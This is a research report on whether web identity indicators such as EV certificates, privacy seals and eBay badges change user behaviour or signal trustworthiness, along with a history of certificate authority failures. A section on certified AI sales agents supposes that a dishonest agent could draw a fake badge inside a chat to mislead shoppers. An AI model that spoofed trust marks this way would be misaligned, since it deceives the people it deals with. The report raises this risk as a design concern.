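The card figures are shares of the suggestions Chrome offered, and the other figures are rates per page visit. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For forms, the interval excludes a fall of more than 0.30 percentage points. If the missing name had stopped 1 in 100 form submissions, the rate would have fallen by about 0.43 points, which is outside the interval. The estimate for card details is less precise, and its interval includes a fall of up to about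 1.2 points.

The only clear change was in Page Info, the panel that opens when someone clicks the security indicator beside the address. People opened it over ten times as often when the company name was shown, but they seldom did anything inside it. They looked at the certificate's details on about 22 of every million page loads with the name and 17 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the name may have attracted accidental clicks because it was large, or that people were curious about it but didn't use it to make decisions.

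The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites, using data from people who had agreed to share their browsing history with Google. They ran three tests per site, 60 in all, and about three would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Six did, five of which were falls in the number of visits. Only one result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. On that site, people without the indicator made an average of 14.31 visits, compared with 18.57 for people with it, a difference of 4.26 visits (interval 2.20 to 6.32).

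A drop of 23% would matter a great deal to the site's owner. However, the figures did not adjust for differences in how much people used the web overall, which may account for some of the gap. Thompson and colleagues did not name the site, and the data do not show why it was different. The indicator may have influenced visitors to a few sites even though it had no measurable effect on most behavior across all sites.

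### Wrong addresses and wrong countries

The Chrome experiment imitated an attack in which the company name was missing but everything else, including the address, looked right. It did not test a fake PayPal site at an obviously wrong address, where the missing name might prompt someone to check the address and discover the fraud. Users might also have reacted in ways that Chrome did not measure, such as entering a throwaway password.

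The experiment also differed from a real attack in that the people in it were on genuine sites, which many of them presumably knew well and had reached in their usual way. Someone who has followed a link in a strange email has more reason to be suspicious and might look harder at the address bar.

In a survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to tinyurl.com, not Google. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and only 13% identified it by its real address. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them designed to emphasize the part that identifies the site, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant felt "very comfortable" because the address looked the way a Google address should. These results make it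 less likely that a missing EV name would have protected many people at a wrong address, although this address began with Google's real one and no version of the page included an EV name.

Other surveys tested whether people would notice a wrong detail in an EV indicator. The legal name in an EV certificate is not unique. A researcher had registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in another US state and obtained an EV certificate for it. Browsers showed a country code beside the name, which could in principle help people spot a foreign company with the same name as a local bank. In the surveys, 592 people in the United States saw a PayPal login page, and 650 people in the United Kingdom saw an HSBC page. Some saw the correct country code, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil.

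The country code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Depending on the group, 56% to 68% of the Americans and 44% to 56% of the British felt very comfortable. No more than 8% of any group found the code odd, and noticing it did not always make people suspicious. One person wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." When people explained what reassured them, they mentioned the padlock, the design of the page or their familiarity with the company. About 1% mentioned the EV indicator.

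A final pair of surveys, with 595 people in the two countries, compared two Safari designs. The older one showed the company's legal name in place of the web address, and the newer one showed the address in green. Comfort levels were again similar. In the American survey, though, 13% of those who explained their answer after seeing the legal name complained that they couldn't see the address, compared with 4% of those who saw the green address.

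### Evidence that some people use indicators

*Website Identity Notification* (Stojmenovic, Spero and colleagues, 2019) reports more encouraging results. The study tested a prototype with simple notices that showed whether a website's identity had been verified. The findings suggest that the notices can help people tell real sites from potentially fraudulent ones. However, some users distrusted the notices and wrongly believed they could judge a site by its appearance, so the researchers consider it essential to teach people what the notices mean.

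*Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation* compared redesigned certificate displays with those of Internet Explorer 7. According to Thompson and colleagues, the 40 participants found the new displays easier to understand and felt more confident using them, but the study did not test whether the displays helped people spot the kinds of attack Thompson and colleagues considered. In *Why phishing still works*, an eye-tracking study by Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), participants detected only 53% of phishing sites even though they knew to look for them. People who spent longer looking at the browser's own controls detected more. The indicators may have helped them, or careful people may both look at indicators and notice other clues.

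The best evidence that a small mark can affect people's intentions comes from a Google study of the padlock. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) showed 1,880 people an unfamiliar online plant shop and asked them to consider whether it was safe to order. Some saw a padlock beside the address, some a different icon and some no icon.

Of the people shown the padlock, 44% mentioned it, and 89% of those said they would continue with the order. Of the people shown no icon, 26% mentioned that the padlock was missing, and only 17% of those said they would continue. Combined with the study's figures for people who did not mention the padlock, these results imply that about 78% of everyone shown the padlock would have ordered, compared with about 50% of those shown no icon.

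That effect is much larger than any in the Chrome experiment, for several possible reasons. The shop was unfamiliar, so people couldn't rely on experience. The question mentioned safety, which encouraged them to look for signs of it. They also already knew the padlock, whereas few people seem to have learned what the EV name meant. Finally, they only had to say whether they would order, so refusing didn't mean giving up plants they actually wanted.

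The padlock also shows that an indicator can influence people without informing them. It meant only that the connection was encrypted, but just 11% of participants gave that meaning alone. About half believed it meant the site was a safe place to enter data. Fraudsters can encrypt connections too, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used certificates. Anyone who ordered because of the padlock was relying on a sign that most phishing sites also had. When the researchers then showed participants the browser's details panel, it reassured them in every group.

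### Why browsers moved the company name

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it into a details panel in 2019. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, said in its announcement for Chrome 77 that the main reason was research showing that users do not make safer choices when the name is displayed. They enter passwords and card numbers whether or not it is there.

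Chrome's security team also objected to the indicator because it took up space, could display company names that confused people, and conflicted with a plan to treat a secure connection as normal and stop giving it a positive mark. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock too, with an icon that resembles a settings control.

The team conceded that no single study had conclusively shown the EV indicator to be completely ineffective, or proved that a better design could not work. It relied on the research as a whole and its own design principles. Its description of the evidence seems fair. Google had an interest in the result, since its own employees ran the largest study and its browser benefited from the simpler display. But the Carleton University and Stanford–Microsoft laboratory studies had similar findings a decade earlier, and Microsoft itself had introduced the green bar.

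Chrome had to decide whether one existing mark deserved its place in the address bar, and the experiments provide good evidence for removing it. They provide much weaker evidence about a mark that people have learned to expect, or one that appears at the moment of a risky decision, so a general claim that identity marks can't work is harder to justify.

### The EU's display rule

The European Union, by contrast, requires browsers to display the identity information in qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which identify the organization behind a website. Article 45 of its revised digital identity law, eIDAS, sets this requirement and also requires browsers to recognize the certificates. A comment in Mozilla's Firefox code describes a QWAC as essentially the EU's version of an EV certificate.

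Dikshit (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, describes open letters from security researchers and browser makers who feared that the requirement would harm trust and interoperability on the web. Supporters emphasized the expected benefits and called some of the objections disinformation. Part of the dispute was about who decides which issuers a browser must trust, but the display rule also raised the question of whether people act on certificate indicators, which the EV experiments had tried to answer. The Internet Society's *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates* argues that, in years of experience, showing users more security information has not made them safer.

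One approach separates identity from encryption. The website keeps its ordinary certificate, which can be a free DV certificate, for the encrypted connection and publishes a QWAC alongside it to verify its identity. According to documentation in Chromium's code, a page can include a link to the QWAC. The browser downloads it, checks that it belongs with the certificate securing the connection, and can then show the organization's name.

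The EU set the technical standards in Implementing Regulation 2025/2527, which the software company iGrant.io summarizes in *Understand the EU Implementing Acts for Digital ID*. Lindsay (2026), whose company promotes QWACs, writes in *Who killed the EV cert?* that browsers must support them from January 2027. Mozilla's *qwacs ui for focus* records that version 150 of Firefox Focus, a privacy-oriented mobile browser, gained a QWAC display in 2026. For desktop Chrome, Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* adds text and an icon to the certificate row in Page Info, but only when a developer switch for unfinished features is on.

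Few people are likely to see a verified name if Chrome keeps it in the Page Info panel. During the two weeks of the 2019 experiment, only 0.45% of users without the EV indicator opened Page Info. A browser could therefore comply with a display rule by putting the name there without informing most consumers. Moving the name back to the address bar would make it visible, but the EV experiments give little reason to expect that people would act on it.

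### Warnings instead of marks

The padlock and the EV name are passive indicators at the edge of the screen, which people can ignore. An active warning interrupts the user. *You've been warned*, a study of phishing warnings, describes one design in which the browser dims a suspected phishing page and makes the user choose whether to leave or continue. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers focus on active warnings when a site's identity is suspicious, for example because its address closely resembles a popular site's.

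The laboratory results support this advice, with some reservations. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, nearly half of the participants stopped at a full-page warning, although almost none had reacted earlier to missing security indicators. Jackson and colleagues found that lookalike sites fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one, even though the warning was only a yellow "suspicious page" message. The comparison is imperfect because the sites with warnings imitated PayPal, while the others imitated Bank of the West, which no participant had heard of before the study. When the browser blocked a known phishing site entirely, nobody accepted it as real.

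Warnings work partly because they appear only when something seems wrong and don't require people to remember what should have been on the screen. Thompson and colleagues note that redesigned warnings about faulty certificates have led fewer people to click past them, and they cite studies in which people ignored warnings less often in everyday use than in the laboratory.

But a browser has to detect a problem before it can warn anyone. Lists of known phishing sites are never complete, and the readers of the help file in 2006 took the absence of a warning as evidence that a page was genuine. People would also learn to click through warnings if false alarms were frequent. A browser could not sensibly interrupt users at every site without EV, because most legitimate sites don't have it. A missing EV certificate would be a useful reason for a warning only at sites expected to have one.

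### Consumers dealing with certified agents

None of these experiments tested a badge on an AI agent, but some of the findings should carry over. Suppose an app connects a shopper with sales agents from different shops and puts a small badge beside the certified ones. A shopper concentrating on the price of a bicycle is likely to overlook a missing badge for the same reason that Chrome users overlooked a missing company name. Even in the padlock study, which asked people to think about safety, about three quarters of those who saw no icon did not mention the missing padlock.

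Shoppers would probably also overestimate what the badge means. People took the padlock to mean that a site was safe, and the few who used Sobey's three lights treated them as a measure of trustworthiness. A shopper could easily read "level 3" as a grade for the agent's honesty, when it only shows that the agent's owner has allowed it to make purchases. More levels would give people more to misunderstand, and Sobey's participants made little use of the difference between the two higher levels even when they were looking at the lights.

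An agent's badge could also be easier to spoof. An agent in a chat can produce text and images, so a dishonest one could display a fake badge inside the conversation, much as a picture-in-picture page displays a fake address bar. Several of Sobey's participants looked for security logos in the page content, where any website can put them. The app would need to show the real badge somewhere the agent can't draw, and shoppers would need to know where that is.

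The Chrome result is weaker evidence about how people would choose between unfamiliar agents, because users in that experiment were mostly doing routine tasks on established websites and the indicator disappeared without an announcement. The difference is much easier to see if an app lists ten unknown agents side by side and only four have badges. The padlock study suggests that a familiar mark could then change many people's stated intentions. It doesn't establish how often they would pay more for a certified agent or reject a cheaper one without a badge. Because stated preferences predicted use so poorly in Sobey's study, an app maker should test the badge by measuring real purchases, including those from agents that should arouse suspicion.

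The app could also check the certificate and interrupt the shopper only when it finds a problem. For example, it could refuse to send a payment if the issuer has revoked the agent's certificate, or warn the shopper if the agent claims to represent a shop that its certificate doesn't name. The shopper would not have to notice a badge or understand the levels, but would depend on the app maker to choose the right rules.

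## Whether certified parties behave better than uncertified ones

When an app checks certificates for its users, they don't have to notice the certificates themselves. But the check helps only if certified agents behave better than uncertified ones.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well a certificate separates good parties from bad ones:

P(certified | good) / P(certified | bad).

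A recipient who sees an agent's certificate should revise the odds that the agent is good using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. The recipient multiplies those odds by the share of good agents that hold the certificate, divided by the share of bad agents that hold it. Edelman (2009) shows in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a certificate should therefore raise a consumer's trust only if trustworthy parties hold it more often than untrustworthy ones.

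Among the hinge supplier's 1,000 purchasing agents, 950 are good and 50 are bad, so the odds that an agent is good are 19 to 1. Suppose that 380 of the good agents, or 40%, have a certificate. What the supplier can infer then depends on how many bad agents have one:

| Bad agents with a certificate | Likelihood ratio | Odds that a certified agent is good | Bad share of certified agents | Bad share of uncertified agents |
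|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 (4%) | 10 | 190 to 1 | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 | 19 to 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.5 | 9.5 to 1 | 9.5% | 1.7% |

The certificate is strong evidence in the agent's favor at a ratio of 10, no evidence at 1, and evidence against the agent at 0.5. At 0.5, a supplier that can tolerate a 3% risk of default should refuse the certified agents and serve the uncertified ones, though few suppliers would know enough about the ratio to do so.

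The starting odds matter too. If half of all purchasing agents were bad, one in 11 certified agents would still be bad with a ratio of 10.

### Fees and the issuer's incentives

An issuer can raise the ratio by rejecting bad applicants, but it may not need to if the certificate is so expensive or difficult for them to get that they don't apply. The economist Michael Spence described this mechanism in 1973, using education as an example. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if able students find a degree easier to earn, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. This works only if the qualification is worth getting for good applicants but not for bad ones.

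A flat fee doesn't normally meet this condition, because everyone pays the same amount and the dishonest may gain more. Suppose an honest purchasing agent saves its owner $30 per order by buying on credit, while a dishonest one obtains $1,000 worth of hinges and never pays. The honest agent's owner would need six orders to recover a $177 fee, while the thief would need only one.

If the issuer charges $1,100 and revokes the certificate after the first unpaid order, the thief loses $100, while the honest owner recovers the fee after 37 orders. Without revocation, the thief would be in profit by the second order. Tests of conduct can also create the necessary difference in cost, since a careful agent may pass at once while a reckless one needs expensive repairs.

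But the issuer may not want a high ratio. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with a monopoly can earn the most by revealing very little. Suppose agents are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally common, and only the certifier can tell them apart. If each certificate states the agent's exact value, the seller of an agent worth $20 won't pay more than $20 for one. The most profitable single fee is $50, which only sellers of the better half will pay, so the certifier earns an average of $25 per agent.

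Now suppose the certifier gives an identical certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that an agent without one is worthless. Certified agents are worth $50 on average, so every agent is willing to pay up to $50. The certifier earns twice as much, but buyers learn nothing from the certificate because every agent has the same one.

This result depends on buyers treating the lack of a certificate as strong evidence against an agent, which makes little sense while most agents don't have one. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. But where applicants choose their own certifier, the most lenient certifiers might get the most business. We can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, so we need to look at the records of actual schemes.

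### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed to reassure visitors. To find out whether sites with the seal deserved more trust, Edelman examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites, using TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list.

The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman served on the advisory board. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that each address received. It installed the programs that sites offered, using separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for excessive pop-ups, security exploits, scams and links to bad sites.

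Edelman compared TRUSTe with BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal connected to the Better Business Bureau:

| Status | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

These figures give TRUSTe's seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Most sites with the seal were fine, but the seal should have made a visitor trust them slightly less. The result held after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

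Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which less trustworthy sites sought the seal more eagerly and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. If TRUSTe had accepted every applicant, and good and bad sites had been equally likely to apply, the ratio would have been 1, so lax checks alone cannot explain a ratio below 1. Bad sites must have been more likely to apply, or have had something else in common with the sites that did.

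TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and some of its rules, such as the requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails, only repeated the law. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for certification, so it lost income when it rejected or expelled one.

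BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but this figure is based on only three bad sites and could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the favorable result also holds among more complex sites, but his table shows a negative estimate for those sites, which could also be due to chance. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the program to new applicants.

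Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, which could explain why sites kept paying for TRUSTe's seal even if it was a bad sign that visitors should eventually have learned to ignore. Slow learning would let a certifier build a reputation with good early members and then sell its seal to worse ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad SiteAdvisor rating, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend fits the theory, although Edelman had to use later ratings to judge how sites had behaved years earlier.

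TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also disputed some of Edelman's examples. Two of the four sites had left the program, and TRUSTe said a third was on its list because of a database error. The objection to using SiteAdvisor's ratings is partly fair, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so its value to them depended on the behavior they cared about.

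The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection regulator, later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), and its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that TRUSTe estimated it had missed fewer than 10% of its reviews. These lapses began around the time Edelman's data end, so they can't explain his result, but they support his view that TRUSTe checked its members too little.

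### Accurate certificates with misleading names

TRUSTe awarded a seal that implied good conduct without having much evidence of it. EV certificates cover a narrower claim, which certificate authorities check more carefully, but two researchers showed that a bad applicant could pass the checks cheaply.

One was Ian Carroll, who registered a second "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. He could use the name because the payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and US states keep separate company registers. Registering the company cost $100 and an EV certificate from Comodo cost $77 (Willison, *12th December 2017*, 2017). The work took him less than an hour (Bram.us, *Extended Validation Is Broken*, 2018). Safari at the time displayed the company name in place of the web address, so an attacker with such a certificate would not have needed a convincing domain. A country code like the one Thompson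 and colleagues tested would not have helped, since both companies are American.

In *First part of phishing with EV*, James Burton describes forming a British company for less than £40 and calling it "Identity Verified", a name chosen to reassure people without imitating anyone. It was a type of company that could leave "Limited" out of its name. Burton added a mobile number to the company's entry in the Dun & Bradstreet business directory by filling in a form. Symantec issued an EV certificate on a free trial in a little over a day, though Comodo had refused the same application. Safari then displayed "Identity Verified" above copies of the Google and PayPal pages.

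Both certificates named a real company that controlled the site, but they could easily have misled visitors. Someone who sees "Stripe, Inc" thinks of the payment company, and someone who sees "Identity Verified" may think it is the result of a check.

The CAs handled these cases inconsistently. Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate after several months, and GoDaddy then issued a replacement and revoked that too. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, complained to Mozilla's policy mailing list that GoDaddy had issued the replacement, but conceded that it was "technically not a mis-issuance". The industry's rules require a CA to revoke a certificate that contains inaccurate or misleading information. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla argued that the name misled users, so the CAs had followed this rule. Others replied that the certificate correctly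 described Carroll's company, which had as much right to its name as the payment company did.

Comodo eventually sided with Carroll, apologizing in Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) and saying that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. Burton recounts in *Final part of phishing with EV* that Comodo soon afterwards issued a certificate for "Identity Verified" through a reseller, then quickly revoked it because users could misinterpret the name.

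Comparing names can catch some of these problems. DigiCert (2018) describes an automatic check that holds an EV request if another customer already has a certificate for an organization of the same name. A new "Stripe, Inc" would then have to get the existing holder's consent or go through a dispute process. The check would not catch "Identity Verified", which doesn't duplicate another organization's name. It could also obstruct an honest firm, such as Burton's hypothetical business that paints stripes on pavements and calls itself Stripe.

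Neither experiment shows how often criminals obtained EV certificates, so they don't give a likelihood ratio for EV. They show that the fee would deter almost no one planning a profitable fraud. A stronger deterrent for a criminal is having to leave a name and address for the police, which matters very little to an honest applicant. Spence's theory requires this kind of difference. However, Burton and Carroll used their real identities, and Burton claims that a stolen ID costs only a few pounds online. Markham (2017), in *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing*, notes Burton's claim that a false address would have worked just as easily.

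Even a perfect identity check would be little help in predicting how a business behaves later. Burton quotes another of Markham's scenarios, in which a shop gets an EV certificate before Christmas, takes orders for a week and disappears before customers realize their orders aren't coming.

### eBay's Top Rated Seller badge

eBay can see whether a seller's customers are satisfied, which a CA can't. In 2009 it introduced a Top Rated Seller badge for sellers who met certain standards on past sales. In the UK, a seller needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of sales in the previous year, 98% positive feedback and average ratings of at least 4.6 out of 5. Ratings of one or two stars could make up no more than 0.5% of the total, with an allowance of two for small sellers. eBay reviewed sellers every month and immediately removed the badge from those who fell short.

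Because the changes were abrupt, *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2013) could compare the same seller's listings for the same product with and without the badge. Across 16 million listings, the badge made a sale 7% more likely, and it was worth about 94p on an item at the median price of £14. Buyers therefore sometimes act on a small mark, at least when comparing unfamiliar sellers side by side.

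The badge's benefit was 11% in categories where few listings had it and 4% where many did. Elfenbein and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that fewer sellers qualify where sellers are less reliable, so a badge there gives buyers more information. The badge also helped sellers with short records more than sellers with long records, whose feedback already helped buyers judge them.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that the eBay badge buyers preferred did identify better sellers. On eBay's US site, it replaced the Powerseller badge, which had depended heavily on sales volume. A senior eBay director told the researchers that the old scheme encouraged sellers to sell more, sometimes at the expense of service, while buyers took the old badge as eBay's endorsement. The new standard cut the share of sellers with a badge from about 10% to 4%.

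Hui and colleagues measured quality by the share of a seller's total transactions that received positive feedback. Buyers who left no feedback lowered the score, which made it more revealing than the usual positive-feedback percentage, on which the median seller scored 100%. Sellers who kept a badge under the stricter rules had higher scores than those who lost one. The measure isn't fully independent of the badge, since eBay also used feedback to award it, but it covers what buyers wanted to know.

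The stricter badge also improved some sellers' conduct. Sellers who lost their badge and regained it within three months raised their quality, while other established sellers changed little in the first six months. Over three months, prices rose almost 3% for sellers who kept the badge and fell about 3% for those who lost it, both relative to sellers who never had one.

In 2016 eBay changed the criteria again because it considered it unfair that sellers could lose the badge for reasons beyond their control, such as a courier's delay. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) reports that eBay dropped most customer ratings and relied on cancelled orders, claims the seller failed to resolve and tracking data showing when the seller shipped an item. Sellers improved on these measures. The clear target motivated those just below the threshold to improve much more than those just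 above it, who had little reason to go further.

*When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that buyers valued the badge more in categories where eBay's new criteria closely matched customers' own reports. The researchers advise platforms to watch for sellers who neglect anything the badge doesn't measure.

A badge also matters less when buyers have other protection. *Reputation and Regulations* finds that eBay's buyer protection program reduced how much extra buyers paid badged sellers. The program also led sellers to improve and drove out more of the bad ones, so it partly replaced the badge.

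### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades, like eBay's badge, are based on observed conduct, but a public inspector does the observing. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants in 1998. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputes this finding. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Southern California had recently suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so cases there would have fallen as the outbreak faded, even without grades. The paper's 2018 draft used hospital data from 1983 to 2009, more than five times as much as the original study, along with separate records of reported illnesses,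 and did not confirm the 20% reduction.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that further checks supported their conclusion, but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, not with the rest of Southern California. The critics responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the outbreak had peaked in 1994, just before the original data began, and that adding two earlier years removed the evidence of an effect. They also discussed whether the grades improved hygiene in neighboring counties, which would also undermine the original comparison. The critics have the stronger case, since an outbreak that faded across Southern California would produce the pattern Jin and Leslie report.

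The dispute is about health, and a grade could still separate clean kitchens from dirty ones without measurably reducing hospital admissions. The evidence that customers and restaurants respond to bad results is better. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores reduced purchase intentions by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

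Voluntary disclosure can make grades less informative. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to have their grade posted online, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, but among those that earned an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones, perhaps because a restaurant with a strong reputation can show confidence by not posting its grade. A customer who avoided every restaurant without a posted grade would have missed some of the cleanest.

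### Conduct records for agents

eBay and the restaurant inspectors grade what a seller or a kitchen has actually done. They repeat the assessment, and poor conduct costs the holder its badge or earns it a worse grade. They also don't depend on selling certificates. eBay makes its money from trade on its site, and in the US it even gave badge holders a discount on its commission. TRUSTe lacked all of these features in practice, although it had promised annual reviews.

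None of the agent schemes bases its grade on how an agent's past orders turned out. AIUC-1 comes closest with its quarterly tests, but vendors pay for them, and they measure behavior under test rather than in dealings with customers. An Agent Reliability Profile lapses when the agent changes materially, and its approval records come from real use, but at the lower two levels the company assesses itself. Sharif's certificates can be revoked very quickly, but this would help only if the CA learned that an agent had misbehaved.

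An online marketplace for business supplies would know which purchasing agents had paid on time, cancelled orders or lost disputes, and it could withdraw an agent's badge after a run of unpaid bills. A supplier would learn more about the risk that an agent won't pay from that record than from a list of the agent's capabilities. The record would not show how an agent handles confidential prices, because a supplier may never discover a leak.

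Such a record would also be less stable than a seller's. A shop's habits usually change slowly, whereas the furniture maker can replace the model behind its agent overnight. eBay's minimum number of sales keeps out honest newcomers as well as fraudsters, and a similar rule for agents would have the same effect. The marketplace might therefore reset part of the record after a major change, or let a new agent place only small orders until it had built up a record.

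A dishonest owner could also abandon an agent with a bad record and register another. Identity checks would help here, even though an identity certificate alone doesn't predict good conduct. If the marketplace links each agent to a verified company, the unpaid bills stay on the furniture maker's record when it changes agents. But as Carroll's $177 company shows, an owner can still start again by forming a new company, unless the marketplace also identifies the people behind it.

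Outsiders would need data to check whether an agent certificate works. Edelman could test TRUSTe because it published its membership list and SiteAdvisor had rated both members and non-members. An agent issuer could publish its list of certificate holders so that researchers could compare the holders' rates of unpaid orders or reported leaks with those of similar uncertified agents. If a scheme had only a few hundred holders, the result might still be uncertain, as it was for BBBOnLine, which had three bad sites.

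## What certificate misissuance cases show about policing issuers

A published list of certificate holders would let outsiders check whether the holders behave well, but someone also has to check the issuers. On the web, CAs have signed certificates for domains that the applicants did not control, and browser makers have had to decide how to respond. The public incidents show how CAs fail and who tends to notice, but not how often CAs fail, because nobody knows how many failures went undetected.

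### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011 an attacker broke into the account of a company that vetted applicants for Comodo and ordered nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) reports that an internal check at Comodo caught the fraud almost immediately. Comodo revoked the certificates and alerted browser makers, and a week after the attack Mozilla released versions of Firefox that blocked them by serial number. Comodo (2011) knew that the attacker had received one of the certificates, but not whether the attacker had received the other eight.

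Mozilla considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo's certificates, but that could have broken a significant part of the legitimate web. Comodo suspended the partner and added new controls. Comodo had about 15% of the market and lost no business, according to the digital rights group Access Now's *The Weakest Link in the Chain* (2011). SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* describes an earlier, similar failure in 2008, when Eddy Nigg obtained a certificate for www.mozilla.com from a Comodo reseller that did not check domain control at all.

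DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, went bankrupt within weeks of its breach becoming public. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the investigation of the breach for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it showed that the two did not match.

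DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it found but did not tell the public. *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement by its parent company, VASCO, says that an outside audit had concluded that all the fraudulent certificates were revoked. The auditors had missed at least one, which was valid for Google's sites. In August an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

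A Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider exposed the problem by posting a Chrome warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. Chrome had extra checks for certificates on Google's own sites, so it rejected one that other browsers would have accepted. The owners of a smaller site without such checks might never have found out. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder began issuing fraudulent certificates.

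Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates but could not determine the total, because the intruder had tampered with logs stored on the compromised servers. In early September, the Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its website certificates had earned less than €100,000 in the first half of the year. VASCO (2011) later estimated its own losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million.

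DigiNotar was probably easier to remove because it had only about 0.016% of the market. But it had also behaved much worse than Comodo. It hid the breach for over a month, and the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed its certificates.

### Symantec

Over several years, Symantec's own employees, rather than attackers, issued test certificates for domains that belonged to other companies. Google found out in 2015, when it discovered one for google.com while monitoring public certificate logs.

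Symantec first admitted to misissuing 23 test certificates. It said an "exhaustive review" of more than 100,000 test certificates dating back to 1995 had found only two more. Google (2015) then found several more with a few minutes' work in the public logs. Six days after Google shared them with other browser makers, Symantec announced finding another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes that Symantec staff would have had access to the private keys needed to impersonate the sites.

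Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all of its certificates. In 2017 Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, used log data to find more than 100 certificates that Symantec had issued without proper validation. The investigation that followed exposed further failures, including in Symantec's oversight of four partner companies that it had let validate applicants and issue certificates, much as Comodo had relied on its resellers. Symantec took away the partners' ability to issue certificates that year.

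By then Google and Mozilla were planning to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, a process that ran into 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Browsers had continued to trust Symantec for about two years after the first discovery, even though it had given an inaccurate account of its own failures.

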